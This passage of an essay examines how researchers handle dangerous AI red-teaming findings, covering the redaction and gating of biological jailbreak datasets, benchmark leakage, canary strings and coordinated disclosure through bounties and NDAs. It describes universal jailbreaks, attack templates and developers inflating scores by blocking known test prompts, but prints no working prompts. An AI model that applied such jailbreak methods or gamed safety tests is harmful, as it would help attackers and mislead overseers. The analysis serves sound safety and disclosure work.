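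*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* offers three replies to the objection that history favors people who acted alone. People may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the others. A vote that included the public, instead of only those with access, might have supported Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. And people in past centuries may have been so deferential that a little extra rashness helped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, treats the historical record as a reason to reject the principle of conformity.

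The objection is good against a general rule of conformity, but it has less force for biological transcripts. Ellsberg had to release the documents because the public needed to know what was in them. A researcher can warn the public about Model A, against everyone's advice, without printing AP-07 or the answer. If she is wrong to warn them, she causes the developer some embarrassment and gives attackers a hint, which does much less harm than giving them a working prompt.

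Deciding who gets a vote is still difficult. If only people who hold the jailbreak can vote, the panel may consist largely of developers and the testers they pay. Bostrom and colleagues discuss including everyone an action would affect, which for a biological weapon means everybody. A panel could at least include a public-health official and someone with no financial tie to an AI company.

### Do groups use these methods?

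There is little evidence that the questions in RAND's framework help research groups decide what to release. RAND tried them out on invented scenarios and did dry runs with its own existing projects. The working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, does not give the results, so readers can't tell how many projects RAND scored, how many it restricted, or whether two people who scored the same project agreed.

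RAND could easily test whether different teams score transcripts consistently by giving the same ten transcripts to several teams and comparing the results. If one team puts a transcript in the low group and another puts it in the high group, the scores add little to the scorers' opinions. RAND suggests that institutions log their decisions and consider publishing anonymous case summaries or totals, which would also help.

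The Forum called its tiers preliminary and said it would refine them, but the issue briefs in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which run to the end of July 2026, include no revised version. Some of the best-known recent work doesn't follow the tiers closely. The brief says that the detailed methods of uplift studies should stay within trusted networks or remain private, yet Hong and colleagues published a good deal about the design of their laboratory trial, with the approval of an outside board. FAR.AI named the models with the weakest safeguards, though the Forum advises against drawing undue attention to them. Neither group had to follow the brief, and both may have had good reasons to be more open, but their choices suggest that the tiers have not become a standard for the field.

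Both schemes are voluntary, and a group that ignores them faces no penalty. RAND acknowledges that self-regulation can fall short. The people applying the rules may also have something to gain. A research institute gets attention from a striking result, and its own managers decide whether to release it. The Forum's members are companies, and its private tier keeps the flaws in their products out of the news. There are excellent safety reasons for that tier, but an outsider can't tell whether a company withheld a finding to protect the public or itself.

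The researcher with record B-014 could make her decision easier to trust by publishing a short note with her results. In it, she would state which method she used, what kinds of material she withheld, who reviewed the decision, who paid the reviewers, and whether any reviewer disagreed. This would not help an attacker much if she described the withheld material in general terms.

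## How can a dataset be shared without its dangerous parts?

The researcher with record B-014 has so far either published a field or left it blank. She can also make a field less specific, replace it with something harmless, share it with only a few people, or keep it private and use it to test other people's models. Existing projects have tried all of these methods, often several at once, and each protects against different things.

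### Posting everything

The simplest course is to publish everything, as FAR.AI did with *ClearHarm* in June 2025, when it put all 179 questions on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. The team thought older test sets contained too many requests a model might properly answer, such as medical advice or arguments for extreme political opinions. It wanted questions that would stay harmful however they were reworded, like the technical ones FAR.AI later wrote for its leaderboard.

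To get such questions, the team asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to suggest kinds of request that a model should refuse, chose five kinds of weapon from the suggestions, and asked for examples of each. They released the resulting set as a starting point and encouraged others to build a larger one.

The best argument for posting the questions is how FAR.AI made them, although its announcement doesn't use this argument. If a commercial chatbot will write these questions for anyone, a hostile reader gains little from the list. The set also contains no attack prompts or answers. However, the announcement mentions no review by biologists, and a chatbot could produce a sensitive question by accident. A biologist could read all 179 questions in an afternoon, so there is little excuse for skipping that review.

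### Why nobody can take a dataset back

If FAR.AI deleted ClearHarm, the copies would remain. Attack prompts spread especially easily because testers collect them. Timm and colleagues built their testing toolkit from ideas they found in papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and Maple and colleagues drew on published research and community submissions. Someone who regrets posting a jailbreak can't remove it from either collection.

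Public questions can also end up in models' training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a simple way to detect this. The researchers gave each of four public base models (models that have not yet had most of the training that turns them into assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let the model keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question and answer exactly, apart from capitalization and spacing.

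Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a coding test, and 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a set of difficult science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of the coding test and none of the science questions. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last of the four models. That penalty is harsh, since ERNIE could surely have solved some of the questions without having seen them, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on leaked material.

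None of the 20 tests covers jailbreaks or biological weapons, so the study can't show how far sets like ClearHarm have leaked. The harm from a leak depends on what the test measures. If a model has memorised the answers to a test of hazardous knowledge, it looks more dangerous than it is. It is worse if a model has learned to refuse ClearHarm's 179 questions, because it then looks safer than it is. This can happen without the developer cheating, since well-known test questions may end up in the datasets used for safety training.

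### Redaction

In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) describe the most detailed redaction plan of any project here. They wrote 24 scenarios about the misuse of biomedical research and worded each one 20 ways, for a total of 480 prompts. They sent these to five commercial models and graded the 2,400 answers from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a complete procedure that someone could follow).

Zhu and colleagues plan to share answers with grades 0 and 1 after routine screening. Grade 2 answers, which contain some technical detail, may need redaction first, and complete grade 3 answers stay out of the public release. The paper's reported rates imply that about 57 of the 2,400 answers received grade 3 and about 810 received grade 2, so someone may have to check about a third of the answers for details to redact.

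The plan also relies on accurate grades. A computer program assigned them, and Zhu and colleagues checked it against human judgements of 250 answers. It caught 91.1% of the answers that the humans put at grade 2 or above. If it did equally well on the full set, roughly 70 detailed answers would carry a harmless grade, and only the routine screening could keep them from being published. The estimate is rough because the 250 answers were not a random sample, but a team that redacts by automatic label should expect to miss some detailed answers.

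Zhu and colleagues replace the biological content of the prompts with placeholders and keep the form of the request. This removes most of the data hazard but much less of the template hazard, since readers can fill the placeholders with their own subject. Blurring the wording of an attack prompt may not help much either. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because developers block them, while the idea behind a jailbreak carries over to new wording. To redact AP-07 properly, the researcher would have to remove the idea as well as the words, which would leave very little for an engineer to learn from.

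In FAR.AI's public report, Timm and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by cutting whole fields. They print two shortened transcripts, one about chemistry and one about cyberattacks, but none about biology. Both transcripts include the harmful question and parts of the answer but leave out the attack prompt.

### Publishing only the scores

Researchers who publish only scores still have to decide how much to break them down. FAR.AI published results for each model in each domain, along with the cost of finding a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts that cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 across all domains and $24 in its weakest domain, cyberattacks.

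Maple and colleagues withheld more in version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, published in October 2026. They reported an overall grade and resilience gap for each of the eight models, but pooled the results for each kind of harm across models. Readers can see that indiscriminate weapons had one of the largest increases in unsafe answers under attack, but not which models were responsible.

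Pooling results across models can hide large differences between them. Suppose seven models give unsafe answers about weapons 2% of the time and an eighth does so 60% of the time. The pooled rate is 9.25%, which isn't close to the rate for any of the models. Publishing only the pooled rate hides the least safe model from attackers, but also from a hospital that would want to avoid it.

Maple and colleagues pooled their results for two reasons. For weapons, they were worried about misuse and expect never to publish anything more detailed. The other reason was accuracy. One consortium member suggested that results this sensitive should appear for individual models only with a margin of error, and version 1.0 can't provide a proper one. It has only 24 questions for each kind of harm and reuses them in many attack prompts, so one odd question can affect many prompts and distort the result. The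 automatic grader also makes more mistakes than the team wants. They plan to publish more detail for other kinds of harm once they can measure these errors, so most of the gaps in the results should be temporary.

People who see only scores also need the grader's error rates to judge how far to trust those scores. For version 0.5 of the benchmark, MLCommons reported that the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81% under attack. Its grader had a 29.7% rate of false "unsafe" verdicts and a 17.1% rate of false "safe" ones, which MLCommons said were not yet good enough for high-stakes decisions.

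A table of scores can also mislead if it leaves out low-scoring models. MLCommons lets developers keep their scores from being published under certain conditions. For the open-weight models in version 1.0, they could do so only if the model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and Maple and colleagues report that none did. The makers of hosted models may have more grounds to refuse.

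### Harmless stand-in questions

Another approach is to write questions that are safe to publish but hard to answer without the dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote all the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* this way, at a cost of more than $200,000. Developers had kept their own tests private, which made it hard for others to study how to reduce the risk, but publishing sensitive questions would have helped attackers.

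Li and colleagues divided knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general science that any student might learn, and the highest is information that directly helps someone make a weapon. They drew the questions for their open test from the middle level, choosing knowledge that someone would need before reaching the dangerous information, that is closely related to it, or that is one component of it. They also left out some areas of biology completely because they thought the test should not list them publicly.

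At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question. Any expert could flag a question as sensitive, and the team removed flagged questions immediately. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. Outside lawyers helped check the dataset against American export controls, which cover some technical information as well as goods.

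This screening removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private and used to check whether scores on the public questions matched scores on the more dangerous ones. They tested two models before and after applying a technique that makes a model lose knowledge of a subject. The technique cut one model's score on the public biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, when guessing would give 25%. Scores on the private questions were similar to those on the public ones both before and after.

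That is good evidence that the stand-ins work, though it comes from only two models. The same project produced both sets of questions, so some resemblance was likely. Li and colleagues point out that a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because it may be able to recall the separate facts but not combine them into a plan.

Stand-in questions are much less useful for testing jailbreaks, because a model has no reason to refuse them. Before Li and colleagues could test a jailbreak on one of their models, they had to alter their questions so that the original model would refuse to answer. A developer could avoid this problem by training a model to refuse questions about a harmless subject, such as the history of lighthouses, and inviting people to break that rule. Everyone could then publish their jailbreaks and the model's answers in full. But people would learn little about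 the extra filters used for biology unless the developer applied the same kind of filters to questions about lighthouses.

### Hidden questions, and tests that the owner runs

MLCommons publishes only some of the questions in AILuminate, its general safety test. Maple and colleagues describe more than 24,000 questions in each supported language, divided between a public set for practice and a private set for official grading. A model that does well on the practice questions but badly on the official ones has probably learned to handle the practice questions rather than to respond safely in general.

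For version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons used 1,200 public AILuminate questions to see how text models behaved before an attack, but kept the attack prompts secret. MLCommons says it keeps the prompts secret to avoid helping malicious users and to stop the test from losing its value. Version 1.0 uses twelve kinds of attack, and the attack prompts are still secret.

The reason for withholding data affects whether it can be published later. *VirBench* tests whether AI systems can find the right records in public databases of virus sequences. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers withhold the full test only to keep the answers out of training data, so they could publish it once they stop using it. However, an attack prompt that still works against open-weight models is no safer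 to publish after its benchmark falls out of use.

A hidden set protects questions only if the owner controls how people use it. It is safest for the owner to run the test and report a score, so nobody else receives the file. This works well for open-weight models, like those in version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, because the owner can download the model and test it on her own computers.

To test a hosted model, the dataset's owner has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer may be able to keep them. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts in its leaderboard tests, so the companies it tested may hold many of the attack prompts that its public report leaves out. This poses little danger to the public, since these companies have to fix the flaws anyway, but it does threaten the next round of testing. A company could block those exact prompts and get a better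 score without making its model much safer. The owner can ask for a contract that forbids the company to keep the prompts, but it is hard to check whether the company has complied.

A biological question set would also have to stay off the public internet, since hiding it from a model during a test isn't enough. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a repeat of an experiment on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, using computer tasks whose grading rules the model was not shown. In 9 of 63 tasks, the model's output included grading rules that were absent from its instructions and from anything it had seen while working. The previous version did this in only one task. Another AI model judged these cases, and each task had only one attempt, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The experiment doesn't show how the rules got into the model, but a file hidden from a model during a test may still be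 publicly available online.

### Marker strings

An easier precaution is to label the data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that the owner puts into a dataset. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, used one in 2022. Developers can search for the string when they gather web pages for training and discard any page that contains it. Testers can later check whether a finished model can produce the string, which would suggest that a page containing it got into the training data anyway.

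The canary string only helps if developers choose to look for it, and the dataset's owner can't force them to. The string is also lost when somebody copies the questions into a new file without it, translates them, or quotes a few in a blog post. A model trained on those versions might learn the questions but not the string, so a model's failure to produce the string doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

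A marker does not stop a person from reading the dataset. It may even help them a little, since a unique string makes copies easy to find with a search engine. The owner can use the same search to discover leaks, which is a good reason to put a marker in a private set too. Adding a marker to ClearHarm or WMDP is sensible and easy, but it would be a poor reason to publish the 900-word answer in record B-014.

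### Access for approved people

FAR.AI limits access to the unredacted version of its leaderboard report to government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers. These readers resemble the "trusted networks" in the Frontier Model Forum's tiers. Timm and colleagues ask applicants for their name, organisation and intended use.

Zhu and colleagues would ask more of people who apply to see the restricted parts of BioDisclose. Applicants should describe their research purpose, where they work and how they will store the data. Successful applicants should agree not to share the material or publish sensitive parts of it, and they may receive only what their project requires. Zhu and colleagues also want everyone who uses the benchmark to accept terms of responsible use. Terms that anyone can accept with a click don't restrict access, though they give the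 owner grounds for complaint later.

The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions by virologists about laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*, and its makers also restrict access to the questions. Restricting access makes sense even without that material, because help with a failed experiment is the same sort of information as the expert's correction in the earlier example. Restriction also keeps the questions out of training data.

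Beam's developer tested the model on all 107 text-only questions in the 24 July 2026 version and reported that it was among the highest-performing models. Because the developer gave the version date and the number of questions, anyone else with access could repeat the test on the same material, but readers without access can't check the result.

Each reader approved for gated access adds a risk that the data will leak, through carelessness, theft or a change of heart. If each reader had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten readers and 39% with fifty. The real chance per reader is unknown, and is probably much lower for a careful laboratory than for a careless one. Still, the calculation supports giving each applicant only the part of the data they need, so that one leak doesn't expose everything.

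### What each project released

The table covers what is public, or will be if Zhu and colleagues carry out their plan. "None" means the dataset doesn't include that piece.

| Project | Harmful questions | Attack prompts | Model's answers | Grading rubric | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm | All 179 | None | None | None | None at launch |
| WMDP | 4,157 stand-ins; 122 sensitive questions withheld | None | None | Correct choices public | Public, by model and subject |
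| Virology Capabilities Test | Restricted | None | None | Restricted | Developers report their own |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | 1,200 public ones in version 0.5; 264 used in version 1.0 | Withheld | Kept for approved reviewers | Public, but not the grader's prompts or thresholds | Overall result for each model; results by harm pooled |
| BioDisclose | 24 scenarios, redacted | Redacted templates | Mild ones screened, detailed ones redacted, complete procedures withheld | General scale public; sensitive details restricted | Public, by model, subject and style of prompt |
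| FAR.AI leaderboard | Examples | General descriptions | Two shortened examples | General criteria and pass marks | Public, by model and domain |

No project in the table published a complete working attack prompt together with a full biological answer. The projects differ much more on whether to publish their questions. FAR.AI posted every question in ClearHarm but was more careful with its leaderboard a year later. By then, experts had rated many of the questions, and the tests had produced working jailbreaks to go with them. This fits the earlier point that two pieces of information can be more dangerous together than either is alone.

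Rubrics get less protection than they should. The public ones in the table are mostly general scales, which are harmless because they only describe what makes answers dangerous in general. A rubric written for one question is closer to an answer key. Zhu and colleagues wrote five critical details for each of their 24 scenarios, and these 120 items may need as much protection as the answers. They plan to restrict the sensitive details of each scenario, which should remove most of the danger if they apply the rule strictly.

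### What restriction costs

Outsiders can no longer check the work on their own, so it matters a great deal who decides whether to give them access. FAR.AI, Zhu and colleagues, VirBench and MLCommons all describe some kind of outside access. The 2025 *Science* scheme named a separate organisation to decide who gets access, but none of these four does. The earlier worry about critics having to ask an interested party for the evidence therefore applies even more strongly here.

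The conditions also favour people who already have a position. A student may not count as an "established" security researcher, and a hobbyist has no institution to put on a form. Asking who someone is before handing over a working biological jailbreak is reasonable, but it is less reasonable when the person wants only the scores behind an average. An owner who keeps everything in one file may end up applying the same test to both requests.

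The four projects also don't specify how long an applicant will have to wait. A three-month delay could make a check pointless, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. The owners could fix some of this with little effort by publishing how many requests they receive, how many they accept, how long a decision usually takes and why they turn people down. For example, if FAR.AI accepted 40 of 42 applicants within a week, there would be little reason to complain about its form.

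Even an approved applicant may not be able to reproduce a score. Zhu and colleagues separate three tasks that people tend to confuse. Anyone with the public labels can redo the statistics, and anyone with the scoring program and instructions can apply the same method to new answers. Rerunning the original test requires the full prompts and the same version of the model. A company can change a hosted model without changing its name, so if the second result differs from the first, researchers can't be sure whether the first was wrong.

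The original records are then the best evidence that the result was real. Maple and colleagues keep every prompt, answer and human judgement, and recommend also storing dates, settings and model versions, so that approved reviewers can settle disputes. So far, one member organisation of the consortium has reviewed how the team carried out the attacks, which is better than no review but not fully independent.

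The researcher with record B-014 could make outside checks easier by asking each applicant what they doubt. Someone who questions the figure of 58 out of 72 can recount it from a list of the 72 verdicts, which could be public because it contains nothing dangerous. Someone who thinks the grader was too generous needs to read the answers, perhaps a sample of ten in a supervised room. Only someone who wants to rerun the test needs AP-07, and the developer may have repaired Model A by the time the researcher approves that person.

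## How does a researcher tell the developer before publishing?

Nobody can repair Model A until its developer knows about AP-07. People who find flaws in ordinary software have long used coordinated disclosure to report them, and most proposals for reporting jailbreaks borrow from it. But the developer of an AI model may not be able to fix a jailbreak completely, as a software company usually can with a flaw, and its staff may learn something about weapons from reading the report.

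### How a report works in software

The American CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has passed reports between researchers and companies since 1988. The steps below adapt its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* for a researcher who has found a flaw in an office program.

1. She reports the flaw to the company, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. If she can't reach anyone, she can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
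2. The company acknowledges the report, so she knows that somebody has it.
3. Engineers check that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is compared with everything else they have to fix.
4. They write and test a fix, and she confirms that it works.
5. Throughout this time both sides keep the flaw secret until an agreed date, which is the embargo.
6. The company and the researcher publish what they know, and users install the fix.

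An embargo needs an end date. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced on a security mailing list that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed (CERT/CC, 2000), and it still uses that period. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that large organisations already struggle to meet the 45-day deadline, so a shorter one wouldn't help. Complete secrecy doesn't work either, because researchers often publish a flaw to force the company to act when they see no other way to get it fixed.

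Others allow different periods. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw. If the company finishes the fix in time, users get another 30 days to install it (Willis, 2025). VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 120-day limit for flaws the security firm finds itself. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* gives the company's targets for publishing flaws it reports in other people's software.

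| Who sets the date | Usual wait | Details |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Often shorter if attackers are using the flaw; longer if the fix means changing a technical standard |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 30 more for users to install a fix made in time |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; no extensions |
| Anthropic, as the reporter | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | A patch or a compelling security reason can change the date |

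If the researcher with record B-014 reported AP-07 on 1 March, CERT/CC's rule would end the embargo on 15 April and VulnCheck's on 29 June. The Frontier Model Forum's example for biological findings is much longer, at 12 months.

Since July 2025 Project Zero has also published a short notice about a week after each report. It gives the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The notice lets other companies that build on the product know a fix may be coming. Willis expects it to draw some public attention to unfixed flaws, but he doesn't think it will help attackers. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the page where the team lists these notices, still shows 90-day deadlines in autumn 2026.

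### Why jailbreaks are harder to fix

Fixes for machine-learning flaws often solve only part of the problem, according to CSET, and they can be expensive or make the system perform worse. Suppose Model A's developer blocks AP-07, and the model goes from answering 58 of the researcher's 72 questions to answering 4. She rewords the prompt and the model answers 41, which is below FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak (54 questions here). The developer could truthfully announce that it had fixed the universal jailbreak while Model A still answered more than half of her questions.

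She and the developer should therefore agree at the start on what counts as a fix. They could require that AP-07 and a set of variants written by somebody else all fail on nearly every question. She would also need permission to keep testing, since confirming the fix means attacking the model again.

Google says that fixing problems of this kind takes long-term work across several disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that some methods are much quicker. Both could be right about different jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks allows a higher rating when a technique exploits a basic capability of the model that will take a long time to patch.

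A developer that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once, so it wouldn't need the extra 30 days that Project Zero allows for software users to install a fix. The developer of an open-weight model can't protect the copies people already have, but telling the developer is still worthwhile because it can improve the next version and warn companies that run the current one.

CERT/CC is likely to publish sooner when a threat is especially serious. That makes sense for software, because users can protect themselves once they know about the flaw, but it would be a bad rule for AP-07.

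It may also be unclear who has to fix the flaw. If a hospital runs Model A behind another company's filter, AP-07 might expose a weakness in the model, the filter or the way the hospital connected them. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between ordinary disclosure and AI security, lists who owns a vulnerability among the unresolved problems and argues that adapting existing processes is "doomed to fail". That is too pessimistic about the simpler parts, because a company can reply to the researcher and agree on a date without settling who owns the flaw.

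Finally, the report itself may be dangerous. Sending record B-014 in full would put the 900-word answer in the developer's inbox and report-tracking system, and perhaps on the servers of a company that runs its bounty programme. Each copy gives more people a chance to read or leak the answer.

### The British guidance of 2025

In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published *From bugs to bypasses*, joint advice on these reports. It uses "safeguard bypass" for what most people call a jailbreak. The advice covers bounty programmes, which pay for findings, and disclosure programmes, which give people a way to report them. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, it draws on AISI's experience testing safeguards and judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

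It also builds on older advice for ordinary software. NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2* tells organisations to signpost their reporting process clearly and let the finder know what they have decided to do.

For AI safeguards, the two agencies recommend a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. They want developers to look for weaknesses and deal with them before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing a conversation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* adds that the agencies warned that sorting reports takes work and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer.

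The agencies also want developers to have mature security practices before they open a programme, because developers without them may mishandle the reports. This advice makes sense for bounties, which attract many submissions, but it is a poor reason to have no channel at all, since people will jailbreak the model whether or not the company is ready. A developer needs very little preparation to provide an address and have someone read and answer the messages.

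The agencies left several questions for further research, including how public a programme should be, what incentives to offer and how to judge severity without knowing where a model is used. Their advice is therefore more useful to a company setting up a programme than to a researcher who wants to know when she may publish.

### What to send, and how

The researcher can keep most of the dangerous text out of her report by sending it in two stages. Her first message would only show that her finding is serious and ask for a secure way to send the rest.

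| Part of record B-014 | First message | Secure channel |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, date and settings | Yes | Yes |
| Topic label and score of 58 out of 72 | Yes | Yes, with the list of verdicts |
| AP-07 | No | Yes |
| Harmful questions | No | One or two, if the developer needs them |
| 900-word answer | No | Only to a named specialist who asks for it |
| Rubric | No | Rarely |
| Proposed embargo and publication plan | Yes | Yes |

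The developer may not need her questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their own biology questions for their bounties, and could try AP-07 on those. If Model A is hosted, the developer may also have a record of her conversation. If she gave staff the conversation's ID and time, they could find the answer without her making another copy. She would have to ask promptly, in case the company deletes old conversations.

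Redacting the model's answer makes the report safer but less persuasive, because the recipient can't tell whether the hidden text is expert advice or simply wrong. The researcher should therefore offer to show the full answer to a specialist at the company.

The secure channel should encrypt the material and limit access to people who need it. An ordinary support inbox is a bad place for AP-07, and a public bug tracker is much worse. She should not paste the transcript into another chatbot to tidy up her report, since that sends it to a second company. One encrypted copy, kept offline, is enough for her evidence.

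A researcher can protect herself against a later dispute by publishing a dated hash of her file. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. Readers can't work out the file's contents from the hash. If the company later claims that she reported something trivial, she can show the original file to a few experts, who can check that it matches the hash.

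She should also word the deadline so that it doesn't read as a threat. Anthropic's rules for reporting software flaws forbid researchers to demand payment as a condition of disclosure, and the company withholds legal protection from anyone whose report involves threats. "I plan to publish the overall score on 30 May and would like to coordinate the date" is better than a warning of what will happen if the company doesn't pay or act. She should also tell the developer that she won't publish the 900-word answer, whatever happens.

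### Which channels exist

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that in August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic was then starting a small, invite-only programme for universal jailbreaks. It ran another in May 2025, again by invitation, which it said would let it give timely feedback on submissions. When that round ended, its participants moved to a new programme for Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

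OpenAI opened its first biology bounty in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. Applicants had to send a brief track record and a 150-word plan. In September, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same sums but required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation, and it took applications for only three weeks.

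The third round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), opened in April 2026. It kept the $25,000 reward but cut the questions to five and listed no prize for using several prompts. It covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme with rolling applications and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme covers OpenAI's leading models, starting with GPT-5.6. Participants in all four versions had to sign an NDA.

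The larger reward may matter. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol costs $14,000 or more, so the old reward would have left a researcher at most $11,000 for her time.

Anthropic's biology bounty has also run continuously since at least March 2026. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Accepted participants receive the company's harmful questions and free access to a version of its latest model for testing. Anthropic's staff grade submissions with an internal rubric, at their sole discretion.

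The table gives the main channels as of mid-2026. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and the terms of Anthropic's cyber programme, come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 account. The rest comes from the companies' own terms.

| Channel | Scope | Who may use it | Reward | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks, starting with GPT-5.6 | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000; less for partial success | Not without consent |
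| Anthropic biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that give detailed answers on biological threats | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Up to $35,000 | Not without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| Anthropic email address | Jailbreaks and other safety problems | Anyone | None stated | Not stated |
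| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form; disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | Any user | None stated | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI email address | Problems with its models; bounty excludes them | Anyone | None stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | – | – | – |

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that companies differ greatly in whether and how they acknowledge flaws specific to AI.

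Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools, which are not much use for reporting a prompt that works on dozens of questions. A user can mark an answer as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't describe the method that produced the answer. The legal form has a question about why the answer was unlawful and a warning that Google may take no action.

They also claim that a researcher who isn't accepted for a bounty, or won't sign the NDA, has nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak. This is slightly too strong for Anthropic, whose software bounty policy of May 2026 lists an email address for reporting jailbreaks. But the company asks for enough detail to replicate the problem and offers no encrypted way to send it in the policy. Its promise to acknowledge reports within three business days is for software flaws and doesn't clearly extend to jailbreaks.

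The Future of Life Institute safety grades that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite don't help much in choosing a reporting channel. In summer 2026 the non-profit gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment, though only OpenAI and Anthropic had a jailbreak bounty. That grade evidently depends on much more than how a company handles reports.

### The report that got no answer

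Barton-Cooper says that when he reported a jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon to xAI in October 2025, he received only an automated reply. He had written to the company's safety email address, which was the right channel because xAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models and sent people to that address.

The account comes only from him, and it can't show whether someone at xAI read the report and acted on it without telling him. Grok did better on biology in FAR.AI's 2026 tests, but xAI may have improved those safeguards for other reasons.

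A software researcher in his position could have gone to CERT/CC. Under the procedure in CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff start planning for publication 45 days after they first try to contact the company, or on another date agreed with the researcher. If the company doesn't reply, the staff warn other firms that depend on the product, send the company a reminder and then publish, so the company knows that staying silent won't keep the flaw secret.

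Barton-Cooper couldn't safely have threatened to publish his prompt. About ten months later, he and Gleave described the report in their essay without giving the prompt. A short notice like Project Zero's, posted a week after he wrote to xAI, would have made the company's silence public much sooner. Attackers would also have learned that xAI had a new problem, but little else if the notice mentioned neither chemistry nor the method.

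Barton-Cooper and Gleave base their suspicion about lawsuits partly on a 2024 warning from legal scholars. They also point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI withdrew its support after public criticism, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start.

This shows that developers worry about liability, but not that the worry contributed to xAI's silence. Having too few staff to answer reports would explain it just as well. Ignoring a report is also legally risky, because the researcher keeps a copy and the automated reply shows that the company received it.

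### The dispute over NDAs

A researcher who joins OpenAI's or Anthropic's biology bounty will probably get a reply, but she has to give up control of what she found. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic lets participants say that its programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal almost anything else. Anthropic may also use and publish their submissions indefinitely.

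Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly that the NDAs have no end date and may stop a researcher from telling a government or another developer. They think the NDAs protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Some testers apparently stay away because of the NDAs. One Hacker News user wrote that the work in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty was very much in their area, but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Others complained that participants have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their submission. Forum comments can't show how many skilled testers refuse, but some software security professionals have the same objection. VulnCheck won't take part in any programme that prohibits publication.

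Both authors have a stake in this. Barton-Cooper had a report ignored, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which publishes comparisons of companies' safeguards and would benefit from looser terms. FAR.AI also tests models for developers, including OpenAI, so Gleave is criticising a company his organisation works with.

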